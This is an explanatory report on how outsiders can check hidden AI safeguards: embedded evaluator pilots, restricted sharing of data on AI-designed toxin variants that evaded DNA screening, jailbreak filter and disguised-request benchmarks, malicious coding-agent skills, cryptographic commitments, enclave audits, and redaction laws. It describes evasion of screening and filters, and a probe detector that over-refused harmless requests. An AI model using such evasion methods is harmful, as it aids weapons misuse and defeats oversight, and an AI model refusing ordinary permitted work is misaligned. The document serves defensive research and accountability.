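Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists testing safeguards among Faculty's tasks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had asked in an open letter for no such commercial ties.

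OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. The blogger Zvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

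Readers will therefore know that something is missing and how it affects the conclusions, even if they can't know what it is. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

Several researchers thought the pilot fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI replied that no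 standards exist for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

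Little of this work covers the classifiers that screen the public's messages. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four groups' tasks, none of which is to attack those classifiers. The nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers for that subject. SecureBio has the first level of access, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish what it finds.

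## Restricted sharing with vetted researchers: DNA screening and AI safety papers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which evaluators and government institutes see their unpublished safeguards. Researchers who study a detector must also decide who sees their data. They can leave the sensitive part with an independent organisation that shares it with people it has vetted.

In October 2025, the journal *Science* accepted restricted sharing with vetted researchers for a study of the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, writes in the company's *When AI Meets Biology* that, to his team's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information before.

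### What the DNA study tested

Laboratories order custom DNA from suppliers. DNA carries the instructions for making proteins, and a few proteins, such as ricin, are deadly poisons. Suppliers therefore check who the customer is and use software to compare each order with known hazards. Some of these systems keep their list of hazards secret. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the Secure DNA Project compares orders with its database in encrypted form, partly so that nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences.

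AI tools can change a protein's sequence in ways that may preserve its function. This is similar to rewording a request, and Horvitz's team called its work the Paraphrase Project. In late 2023, he and his Microsoft colleague Bruce Wittmann designed thousands of variants of ricin, but only on a computer. The screening software at two large DNA suppliers missed them. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that a White House biosecurity official who had read the draft paper told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

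The *Science* paper *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* describes the larger test that followed. In a Microsoft Research podcast, the researchers say the test covered 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins, with a few hundred to a couple of thousand redesigned versions of each. The team ran them through screening software from four developers, before and after the developers updated it.

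Before the update, results varied by program, and in some cases the software flagged barely any of the versions most likely to work. Afterwards, the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade news site GlobalSpec. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) similarly reports that each program still missed a few per cent. A computer predicted which sequences were most dangerous, but nobody made the proteins, so it is not known how many would be toxic.

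### What the team withheld

The major screening programs had an update to address the vulnerability within a week or two of the first discovery, and around July 2024 the team briefed an industry consortium that now has more than 40 members. The team still worried that its data would make it easier for someone to do harm. The experts it consulted disagreed sharply. Some would never share such information, and others thought that nobody could build defences without it.

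Tessa Alexanian, a coauthor who works for the nonprofit that now holds the data, told the Microsoft Research podcast how the team chose. For each item, it asked whether publication would help an attacker who already had the same open-source tools. This comparison let the team publish more. So did the reviewers for *Science*, who asked for details that the team had left out, and the final paper contains much more than the preprint of December 2024, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. Three kinds of material stayed restricted:

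| Restricted material | What a researcher could do with it |
|---|---|
| The redesigned sequences | Measure how many of them another screening program catches |
| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Recount the published catch rates and study the misses |
| The code | Produce new sequences by the same method and test newer software |

The record of which sequences the screening missed is more sensitive than the sequences alone, because an attacker who had it could skip the trial and error that a supplier might notice.

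Readers without access can follow the study's reasoning but can't rerun the study. Even a researcher with all three kinds of material couldn't repeat the "before" test unless the developers had kept their old software and agreed to lend it.

### How a researcher gets access

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit launched in 2024, holds the material. Microsoft describes the procedure:

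1. The researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the researcher and the project are legitimate.
3. The researcher signs an agreement on how they will use the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.
4. IBBIS hands over the data or code.

Alexanian says most applicants should be able to get access, because the process is designed to find reasons to exclude someone rather than to make everyone prove they deserve access. Rejected applicants receive a list of the reasons and can dispute them. Horvitz's team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to stop.

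The rules also allow declassification "when risks subside", but Microsoft gives no date or test for deciding when that has happened. One workable test would be whether all the major screening programs catch the sequences in the record of misses, which could be released once they do.

### Whether anyone has repeated the study

There seems to be no public count of requests, approvals or refusals, and no independent team appears to have published a repeat.

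The same team reused the data in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which tested the four developers' updated programs on shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two programs did well without further changes. A third missed many dangerous pieces, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though alternate versions of both did better. The researchers used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four programs had caught in the first study, so the results provide little evidence about the sequences the programs had missed.

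The paper calls the developers "Provider 1" to "Provider 4", so a DNA supplier choosing software can't tell from it which program raises too many false alarms. Anyone who wants the underlying data has to apply to IBBIS again.

In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues avoided part of the secrecy by testing redesigned versions of harmless proteins in a laboratory. Wittmann and colleagues read the results as evidence that the AI tools tested may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the updated software while keeping it working. Another laboratory could in principle repeat the experiment without handling anything dangerous. However, the experiment doesn't check the catch rates reported in *Science*, and Wittmann and Horvitz were coauthors of both studies.

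James Diggans, a coauthor from the supplier Twist Bioscience, would like the screening test repeated every six months, because the AI tools it used were two years old when the paper came out. A catch rate of 97% against tools from 2023 could be much lower against tools from 2026.

### Objections to the scheme

IBBIS expects applicants to belong to a recognisable institution or to have a good explanation of why they don't. This is less strict than banning unaffiliated applicants, but it puts an extra burden on people who may be just as capable. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), by an independent researcher, examines detectors that read an AI model's internal activity. On standard test data, these detectors separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but one of them blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests when these were about the same topics as the harmful ones. A field that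 excluded independent researchers would miss such findings.

Leaks are harder to deal with, because IBBIS could act against someone who broke the agreement but couldn't get the data back. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If each of 50 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Tiers help because fewer people need the code than the sequences. A leak would do limited harm because a skilled person could build something similar from open-source tools, but for the same reason the restrictions protect less than they seem to. The restrictions do give IBBIS a list of who has a copy. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) makes the related argument that controlling access to the AI tools themselves makes misuse less likely and provides a basis for overseeing how people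 use them.

Wittmann says the team wrote the first paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and two years working out what to publish. Suppliers already had the update, so the delay didn't leave them vulnerable, but for most of that time outside scientists couldn't check the study for mistakes. Alexanian said, "Let's do it faster next time," and later teams should be faster because they can copy the procedure.

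IBBIS's conflicts of interest as gatekeeper are the most serious problem and the easiest to reduce. IBBIS received its endowment from the team whose study data it controls, and its technical lead, Alexanian, co-wrote the study. It also offers its own free screening software. A scientist who suspects that the study is wrong, or that a rival program works better than IBBIS's, has to ask IBBIS for the data. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has refused anyone for such a reason, and having to explain refusals would make that harder. It could also publish the number of requests and refusals each year, and have committee members with no connection to the study decide on applications from critics.

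### A replication contract

Some AI researchers describe the system they tested precisely enough that others can build their own without going through a gatekeeper. *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026) studies a chatbot with an input filter of nine regular expressions. One of them blocks any message containing "grandma" or "grandmother", to defend against emotional manipulation. Maiorano switched the filter off to see how often the model would refuse attacks by itself.

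The number of refusals found depended on the counting method. A program that looked for set phrases found none. A language model that judged the chatbot's answers to a set of reworked prompts found refusals in 56% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of attack. That model came from the same family as the chatbot, so those figures may be too high.

Maiorano published the prompts, their reworked versions and the records of the test runs, but not the program that ran the tests. In its place, the paper has a "replication contract" that lists what a comparable system needs:

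- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how much its answers vary)
- answers of at most 4,096 tokens, and at most five requests a second
- the input filter switched off and the other controls left on

An outsider can build this system, send it the same prompts, and recount the published results from the records, but can't inspect the original program for mistakes. They would also need the exact list of refusal phrases, for which the paper relies on earlier work, because a different list could turn up refusals where Maiorano found none. To repeat the comparison with the filter on, they would need the exact patterns, and the paper describes all nine but doesn't print every one in full. The contract also lasts only as long as Google offers the model.

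In the DNA study, the team restricted the material that could help an attacker. Maiorano released the attack prompts, under terms that limit them to research and education, but withheld the testing program. Maiorano's company, Lumytics, operates that program, so the secrecy probably protects a product rather than the public.

### Labels and malicious files

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious "skills", which are add-ons that give coding agents new instructions and scripts. They scanned 98,380 skills, mainly with regular expressions, and flagged 4,287. After running those in isolation and reviewing the suspicious ones by hand, they confirmed that 157 were malicious and labelled 632 separate problems in them. Fewer than 4% of the flagged skills were confirmed as malicious, so a scientist who had only the patterns would have greatly overestimated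 the number of malicious skills.

The researchers state that their dataset, detection program and analysis scripts are public, so an outsider can run the same scan on new skills and recount the labels. Nobody can collect the original sample from the registries again, because the registry maintainers removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The last step relied on two reviewers to judge whether a skill's author meant harm, and other reviewers might disagree about some cases.

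Researchers can study which kinds of attack are common from the labels alone, but they need the malicious files to test a new detector. A team that considered the files too dangerous to publish could publish the labels and share the files through an application process like IBBIS's.

### Three ways to repeat a benchmark

*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) measured how much five AI systems reveal when someone disguises a request for dangerous biomedical help. The 480 prompts consisted of 24 scenarios, each written in 20 versions. The share of answers with relevant technical details ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 64.0% for Qwen 3.7 Max. Repeating this study could mean repeating the benchmark, the statistics or the test of the systems, and secrecy affects each differently.

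An outsider needs the exact prompts to repeat the benchmark. The public descriptions replace sensitive materials and quantities with placeholders, so readers can see how the researchers built the test and write a similar one, but they can't recover the prompts from them.

Repeating the statistics means grading the saved answers again and recalculating the rates. The main grader follows fixed rules, so the same answer always gets the same grade. Someone with the answers could repeat the statistics years later, even if the AI systems no longer existed.

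Nobody outside the companies can be sure of repeating the test, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately tested the systems as customers get them, with hidden safeguards that a company can change without renaming the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's safeguards blocked 93 of the 480 prompts before the model answered. The researchers counted those as safe and reported that 21.5% of all the prompts produced technical details. Without the blocks, the figure could have been from 21.5% to about 41%, depending on what the model would have written.

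## Apple's 2021 image-matching plan: proving facts about a secret list

An outsider who tests a commercial AI system usually can't tell whether the company has changed its hidden safeguards since the last test. Cryptography can partly solve this problem, because it lets a company prove certain facts about a secret file without publishing it, including that the file hasn't changed. In 2021, Apple planned to use such methods for a list of hashes of child sexual abuse images, because nobody could responsibly publish the list.

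### How the matching would have worked

Apple (2021) described the design in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage, a customer's device would compute a perceptual hash of the photo. A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when someone resizes, crops or converts a picture, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if the file changes at all. The device would compare this hash with an encrypted database of hashes of known abuse images, and attach the encrypted result to the photo.

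The device couldn't read that outcome, and Apple's servers could read it only after an account passed a threshold number of matches, which Apple expected to set at 30. Apple's staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If the photos showed abuse, the staff would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit.

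This design avoids the weakness of Copilot's hashed word list, which anyone could test against a whole dictionary on their own computer. Apple would also have put its list on customers' devices, but an owner who tested pictures against it would not have learned whether any matched. This method can't protect a filter that has to block a message immediately, because blocking the message reveals the match.

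### Safeguards against a tampered list

Apple couldn't check the list itself. NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold such images, so Apple would receive hashes and have to trust that they came from abuse images. Apple's design assumed that other images might get into the list by mistake, or because someone had coerced the organisation that compiled it. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported the safeguards on 13 August, eight days after Apple announced the plan:

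- Apple would use only hashes that at least two child safety organisations, under different governments, had supplied independently.
- The database would be part of the operating system, which is the same for all customers worldwide, so Apple couldn't give one person's phone a different list.
- With every version of the system, Apple would publish a root hash, a short code computed from the whole encrypted database. Customers could compare it with the root hash shown on their own device.
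- At a secure Apple site, an auditor could check that the database with that root hash contained only hashes the organisations had in common, with nothing added, removed or changed. The organisations wouldn't have to hand over their hashes or images for this.

Suppose a government ordered its country's organisation to add the hash of a protest photo. Apple would discard the hash because no organisation elsewhere would have supplied it. The rule wouldn't help if two governments agreed to add the same photo, and Apple promised protection only against collusion within one jurisdiction.

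Apple also gave figures for false alarms. It compared 100 million photos that showed no abuse with NCMEC's hashes and got three false matches. To be cautious, it then assumed a rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that would wrongly flag any given account less than once in a trillion. (Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude, but one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate.)

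The threshold of 30 left a wide margin by this reasoning. If false matches occur independently, even an account with five million photos would average only five false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 is far below one in a trillion. But false matches may not be independent, because people take many nearly identical photos, and someone could create false matches deliberately. Outsiders also couldn't have repeated the test of 100 million photos, since it required the secret hashes.

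### Objections and withdrawal

In *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Parsons called the plan "pervasive surveillance" of the devices Apple sells. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper by security researchers on scanning people's own devices, argues that a company could extend such a scanner to other content with very little work. It gives the example of Green Dam, a program that China ordered in 2009 to be installed on all new PCs. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities.

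A secret list makes this kind of extension harder to notice. According to *Bugs in our Pockets*, it is unclear how anyone would detect an extra target if policy requires the whole list to stay hidden. Apple's safeguards partly address this, but the paper describes an attack that could get past the two-country rule. An attacker alters a real abuse image so that its perceptual hash matches the hash of another picture, such as a photo of a protest. Both organisations could then list the altered image in good faith, and the protest photo would also match.

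Apple's staff would still see that the protest photo wasn't abuse. In the part of the document that 9to5Mac quotes, Apple argued that a planted image would have no effect unless someone also told the reviewers which harmless images to flag and coerced them into doing it. This would make an attack harder, but no root hash covers the reviewers' instructions, so customers would have had to trust Apple about those.

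Programmers took barely two weeks to extract a version of the secret hash function from an existing Apple operating system, and they soon produced pairs of different images with the same hash. Hiding the list does little to stop someone who already has an abuse image and assumes it is listed, because they can alter the image and check on their own computer whether its hash has changed.

Apple gave up the plan after severe criticism from privacy groups, according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024). In August 2023 Apple said it couldn't practically build the system without "ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users".

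Most of the criticism was about putting a scanner on people's own devices and what governments might later demand of it, rather than whether the cryptography was sound. A chatbot company already receives its users' messages on its own servers, so checking them against a list gives it no new access to anyone's phone. People may therefore accept Apple's methods for proving facts about a list more readily for chatbot filters than they did for photos.

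### A commitment, step by step

Apple's root hash served as a commitment, a published code that fixes a secret file without revealing it. A developer could make one for a blocklist as follows:

1. The developer puts the whole pattern list, and preferably the matching program too, into a single file, L.
2. It generates a long random number, r, and keeps it secret.
3. It computes C = H(r, L), where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256.
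4. It publishes C somewhere it can't quietly alter later, such as a newspaper or a public log.
5. Months later, it shows r and L to an auditor, who computes H(r, L) and checks that the result is C.

The developer can't swap the list between steps 4 and 5, because it would need another list and random number that produce the same C. Finding them would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with SHA-256.

An outsider can't work out the list from C. Someone can identify a single hashed word by hashing every word in a dictionary until one matches, but here they would have to guess every pattern at once, in the right order, along with the random number r. The random number matters most when the outsider already knows nearly the whole list. Suppose last month's list leaked, and the developer has since added one word. Without r, anyone could add each dictionary word in turn to the end of the leaked list, hash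 the result and see which one gives C. With r, they would also have to try every possible random number for each word, which is infeasible if r is as long as a cryptographic key.

Nobody needs r until the audit, so the developer can keep it secret until then. A salt can't protect single words in this way, because a filter on a customer's computer needs the salt to check what the customer types.

If C matches, the auditor knows that this exact list existed when the developer published C. A developer accused of political blocking could use this to show that it didn't remove political entries from its list after the complaint. The match doesn't show that the list is any good or that any filter has used it, because a developer can publish a valid commitment to any list.

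A dishonest developer could also cheat by publishing commitments to five different lists and later opening whichever looks best, so outsiders should insist on one commitment per release. Or it could claim to have lost r, and the auditor would then know that something was wrong but not what. Courts sometimes assume that destroyed evidence was unfavourable to whoever destroyed it, and a regulator could treat an unopened commitment the same way.

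### Proving something without showing the list

Opening a commitment requires an auditor who sees the list, and everyone else has to trust the auditor. For some questions, a zero-knowledge proof removes the need for an auditor, because it shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

A taste test illustrates the idea. Anna claims that two glasses of cola are different brands, but Ben can't taste any difference. Ben either switches the glasses or leaves them in place while Anna can't see, then asks her which he did. If the colas were identical, she would be right half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be nearly certain that the colas differ, but he still doesn't know which brand is which.

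To prove the result of a computer program, the prover converts the calculation into a large set of equations and commits to the numbers that solve them. It then has to pass random checks that it would almost certainly fail if the claimed result were false. A developer could publish separate commitments to its filter, a message and the filter's decision, then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that this filter gives this decision for this message. The proof would not reveal the patterns to an outsider, and the developer could keep the message secret too.

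Proofs can also cover properties of the filter. A developer could prove that its filter makes the same decisions on 1,000 test sentences when "gay" replaces "straight", which would address one complaint about C4's word list. A Chinese provider could prove that its keyword library has at least 200 entries labelled as subversion, though the proof wouldn't show that the labels were sensible.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed proofs for systems like Apple's. They divide the criticism into distrust of the list and distrust of the software that uses it, and they offer three kinds of check for the general public:

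- a certificate that outside groups have approved the list
- a proof that a particular lawful image is not on it
- eventual notice to users whose photos matched by mistake

A certificate could reassure people who would never be admitted to an audit at Apple. They would still have to trust the groups that sign it, but they could choose which groups to believe. The proof about lawful images would let a newspaper confirm that its photo of the Tiananmen protests isn't on the secret list. It works only for images that someone asks about, so it can't rule out that other lawful images are on the list.

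This proof is less suitable for a chatbot's word list. Someone who learns that a word isn't on a blocklist may be able to use it in place of a listed word, whereas learning that a news photo isn't on a list of abuse images doesn't help an abuser. A developer could safely offer such proofs for words like "liberal" and "socialist", which Copilot's users would have wanted to check, and refuse them for pathogen names.

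Delayed notices to users would help outsiders count false alarms, which is hard to do when users never find out about them. The delay matters because immediate notices would give evaders the same feedback that email senders get from a spam filter.

Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems, but accept that technology alone can't fully resolve either kind of distrust. A certificate can show that a group approved a list, but not that the group reviewed it carefully.

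Computer scientists have proposed similar proofs for government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* deals with court-ordered surveillance, where publicity could warn the person under investigation. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to what they did and prove in zero knowledge that their actions were consistent. They could also jointly calculate totals without revealing individual cases. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further and lets the public check that secret records obey secret rules, which is close to the position of a chatbot user facing a hidden blocklist. The scheme also prevents records from being backdated.

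The time a proof takes depends on how much calculation it has to cover. Proving a fact about the SHA-256 hash of an 8-kilobyte file, roughly the size of a list of 1,000 words, can take nearly five minutes, though newer methods do comparable work in about ten seconds. That is practical once per release but far too slow for every chat message.

Trained classifiers require much more calculation than word lists, and proving how a developer trained one is harder still. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the overhead of a common kind of zero-knowledge proof as "prohibitively high" for machine learning training. A developer would therefore struggle to use such a proof to show that it had filtered every document in its training data.

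### Audits in sealed hardware

Relying on a chip instead of a mathematical proof takes less computation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software it loaded there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this for AI safety tests in which the developer won't share its model and the auditor won't share its test questions.

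To begin an audit, the enclave starts up with publicly known software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that the key belongs to that software. The developer and the auditor each check the statement, then send in the encrypted model and test. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a signed record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test questions and the test program. This record goes into a public log.

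When someone later uses the model, another enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the user's prompt, the model and the audit score. This protects the user from a company that audits one model and serves another, whether deliberately or by mistake.

The same arrangement would suit sealed tests of suicide and self-harm filters, because neither the company nor the tester would have to trust the other with its secrets. But both would have to trust the hardware maker, which was Amazon for this prototype, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same audit on chips from several makers lets people choose which maker to trust for the score, but it also makes leaks more likely, because breaking any one enclave can expose the model and the test.

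The prototype ran three standard tests, with 500 prompts each, on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Schnabl and colleagues compared four ways of running it:

| | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave, same hourly price | $3.01 | 3.54 |
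| Graphics processor without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

According to the paper's summary, the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor. The second figure seems to be a mistake. By the prices in the table, the ordinary processor costs 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor, and the enclave costs about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on suitable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

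Even at 48 times the cost, a single audit is cheap. A test with half a million tokens would cost $29 instead of 60 cents, though it would take about three days. Protecting every conversation at that price would be much harder to afford.

The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original. An enclave can certify that the smaller model is a compressed copy of the original, but the copy's score is only an estimate of the original's. A blocklist avoids this problem because it is small enough to fit in an enclave uncompressed.

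### Proving that the tested filter is the one in use

A good score is worth little if the company runs something else. Some American voting districts have used updated software that nobody had certified, after officials had certified an earlier version. Anthropic's best-known bounty result likewise came from a prototype that refused too many requests to be usable. The following invented example combines a commitment with sealed hardware to connect a filter's score to the filter in use:

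1. On 1 March, a chatbot developer puts its patterns and matching program into a file, L, and publishes C = H(r, L).
2. On 8 March, the developer sends r and L to an enclave, and an independent organisation sends in its sealed test messages. The enclave confirms that H(r, L) equals C and runs the filter.
3. The enclave publishes a signed result: filter C caught 870 of 1,000 harmful messages and flagged 30 of 1,000 harmless ones.
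4. On 10 June, the enclave that screens live messages loads r and L and recomputes C. It starts only if the code is the same.
5. With each answer, the user receives a signed receipt stating that filter C checked their message. The user's software verifies the chip maker's signature and looks up the score for C.

The user now knows, without having seen the patterns or the test, that the filter that checked their message caught 87% of the harmful test messages and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. The order of the first two steps matters, because a developer that saw the test messages before committing to L could have fitted its list to them.

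The receipt doesn't have to state whether the filter flagged the message. A developer could therefore issue receipts for a silent log filter without telling users that a human may review their conversation. Similarly, a phone in Apple's plan would have sent an encrypted result it couldn't read.

A developer could still let some messages bypass the enclave, but those messages would have no valid receipt. If it skipped the filter for 5% of messages at random, a check of 100 randomly chosen messages would have only about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing this. Random checks would be much less likely to expose a developer that skipped the filter only for a few chosen accounts. The receipt also doesn't prove that the chatbot acted on the filter's decision. To prove that, the developer would have to run the chatbot's model in the enclave too, which would be expensive.

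Updates are the main practical difficulty. A new pattern changes L and therefore C, so a developer that updates its list every week would need a new score every week. Repeating the sealed test that often would gradually reveal its contents.

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) describes a record that could help, an append-only Merkle tree that stores the blocklist. The tree hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in groups until a single root hash remains. A developer can then prove, without showing the entries, that a new version of the list contains everything in the old one.

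For a plain blocklist, where any single match blocks a message, adding patterns can't make the filter miss something it used to catch. If the developer proves that it has only added patterns since March and hasn't changed the matching program, the filter must still catch at least 870 of the 1,000 harmful test messages. It may now flag more than 30 of the harmless ones, so the false positive rate would need to be measured again.

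## Laws that allow redaction: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

A developer can choose whether to publish a commitment to its filter or let an enclave test it, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the largest AI developers to document how they manage the most serious risks. The developers must publish part of this documentation, may redact some of what they publish, and show other parts only to officials or auditors.

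The three state laws share most of their definitions, which come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

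These laws therefore cover a filter for questions about nerve agents but would not cover Copilot's list of embarrassing words. Separate laws such as SB 243 cover filters for suicidal messages.

### What California lets a developer black out

Under SB 53, a large developer publishes a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model it also publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect:

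- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States

It may also redact whatever another federal or state law requires it to hide. In each case it must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

Most of the usual reasons for hiding a blocklist fit one of these grounds. A developer can cite public safety if it fears that publishing the list would help people get around the filter or show a weapon maker what to look up. It can cite trade secrets if it is worried about competitors. Avoiding criticism is not one of the grounds, so a developer that redacted patterns only because they were embarrassing would be breaking the law, though an outsider would have trouble proving it.

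SB 53 doesn't specify how precise the explanation must be. Compare two notes that a developer might print beside a black bar:

1. "We removed 40 patterns because people could reword their requests to avoid them."
2. "We removed confidential and safety-sensitive information."

A reader of the first note knows what is missing and can judge whether the reason makes sense, but a reader of the second can't tell whether the developer is worried about terrorists or competitors. The exception for explanations that would reveal too much is sensible, because a note such as "names of three ingredients" might help an attacker. But the exception should rarely prevent a developer from stating the ground for a redaction.

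A larger gap is that developers have to explain only their redactions. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" reducing risk, but doesn't require patterns or error rates. A developer that writes only "we use automated filters" has nothing to redact and so nothing to justify, while one that writes a detailed framework and then removes the sensitive parts has to explain the removals.

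State officials don't automatically see more of the framework than the public does. Normally every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Martinez points out in a law review blog post that the permission to redact applies only to published documents, so a developer can't rely on it for these summaries. But a summary can simply leave out the patterns. SB 53 exempts these assessments from California's public records law, so a researcher can't get them by filing a request.

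No agency has an express right to read the unredacted framework. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53, could presumably ask a court for access. Employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents may report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and the developer may not retaliate against them. These employees may be the only people outside management who know when a redaction marked "public safety" hides an embarrassing test result.

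### The same clause in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's almost word for word, with the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain it and five-year retention period.

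New York's law differs from California's in other ways. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which gives officials a better argument against a framework that only mentions automated filters. A new office in the Department of Financial Services enforces part of the law and can make rules, including further requirements to report or publish information, so it could try to require developers to disclose filters' error rates without waiting for a new law. California limits the penalty to $1 million per violation, while New York allows up to $3 million for each violation after the first.

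### What the European Union's AI Office sees

The European Union lets officials read more. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, keep technical documentation, and give that documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request.

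That documentation must cover how the developer prepared its training data, including any filtering. An official could therefore ask a company the questions that Stranisci and Hardmeier found unanswered in most technical reports. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. The AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets and other confidential information secret, so giving the AI Office a document doesn't make it public.

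The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office its framework and a report on each new model that describes the model's safeguards and their limitations. Both documents are unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

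Signatories to the EU code publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would undermine a safeguard. The safeguard ground fits circumvention more closely than California's "public safety" ground does. The code doesn't require signatories to mark or explain what they left out, so readers may not realise that anything is missing, although the AI Office can compare the summary with the full document.

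### Annual audits in Illinois

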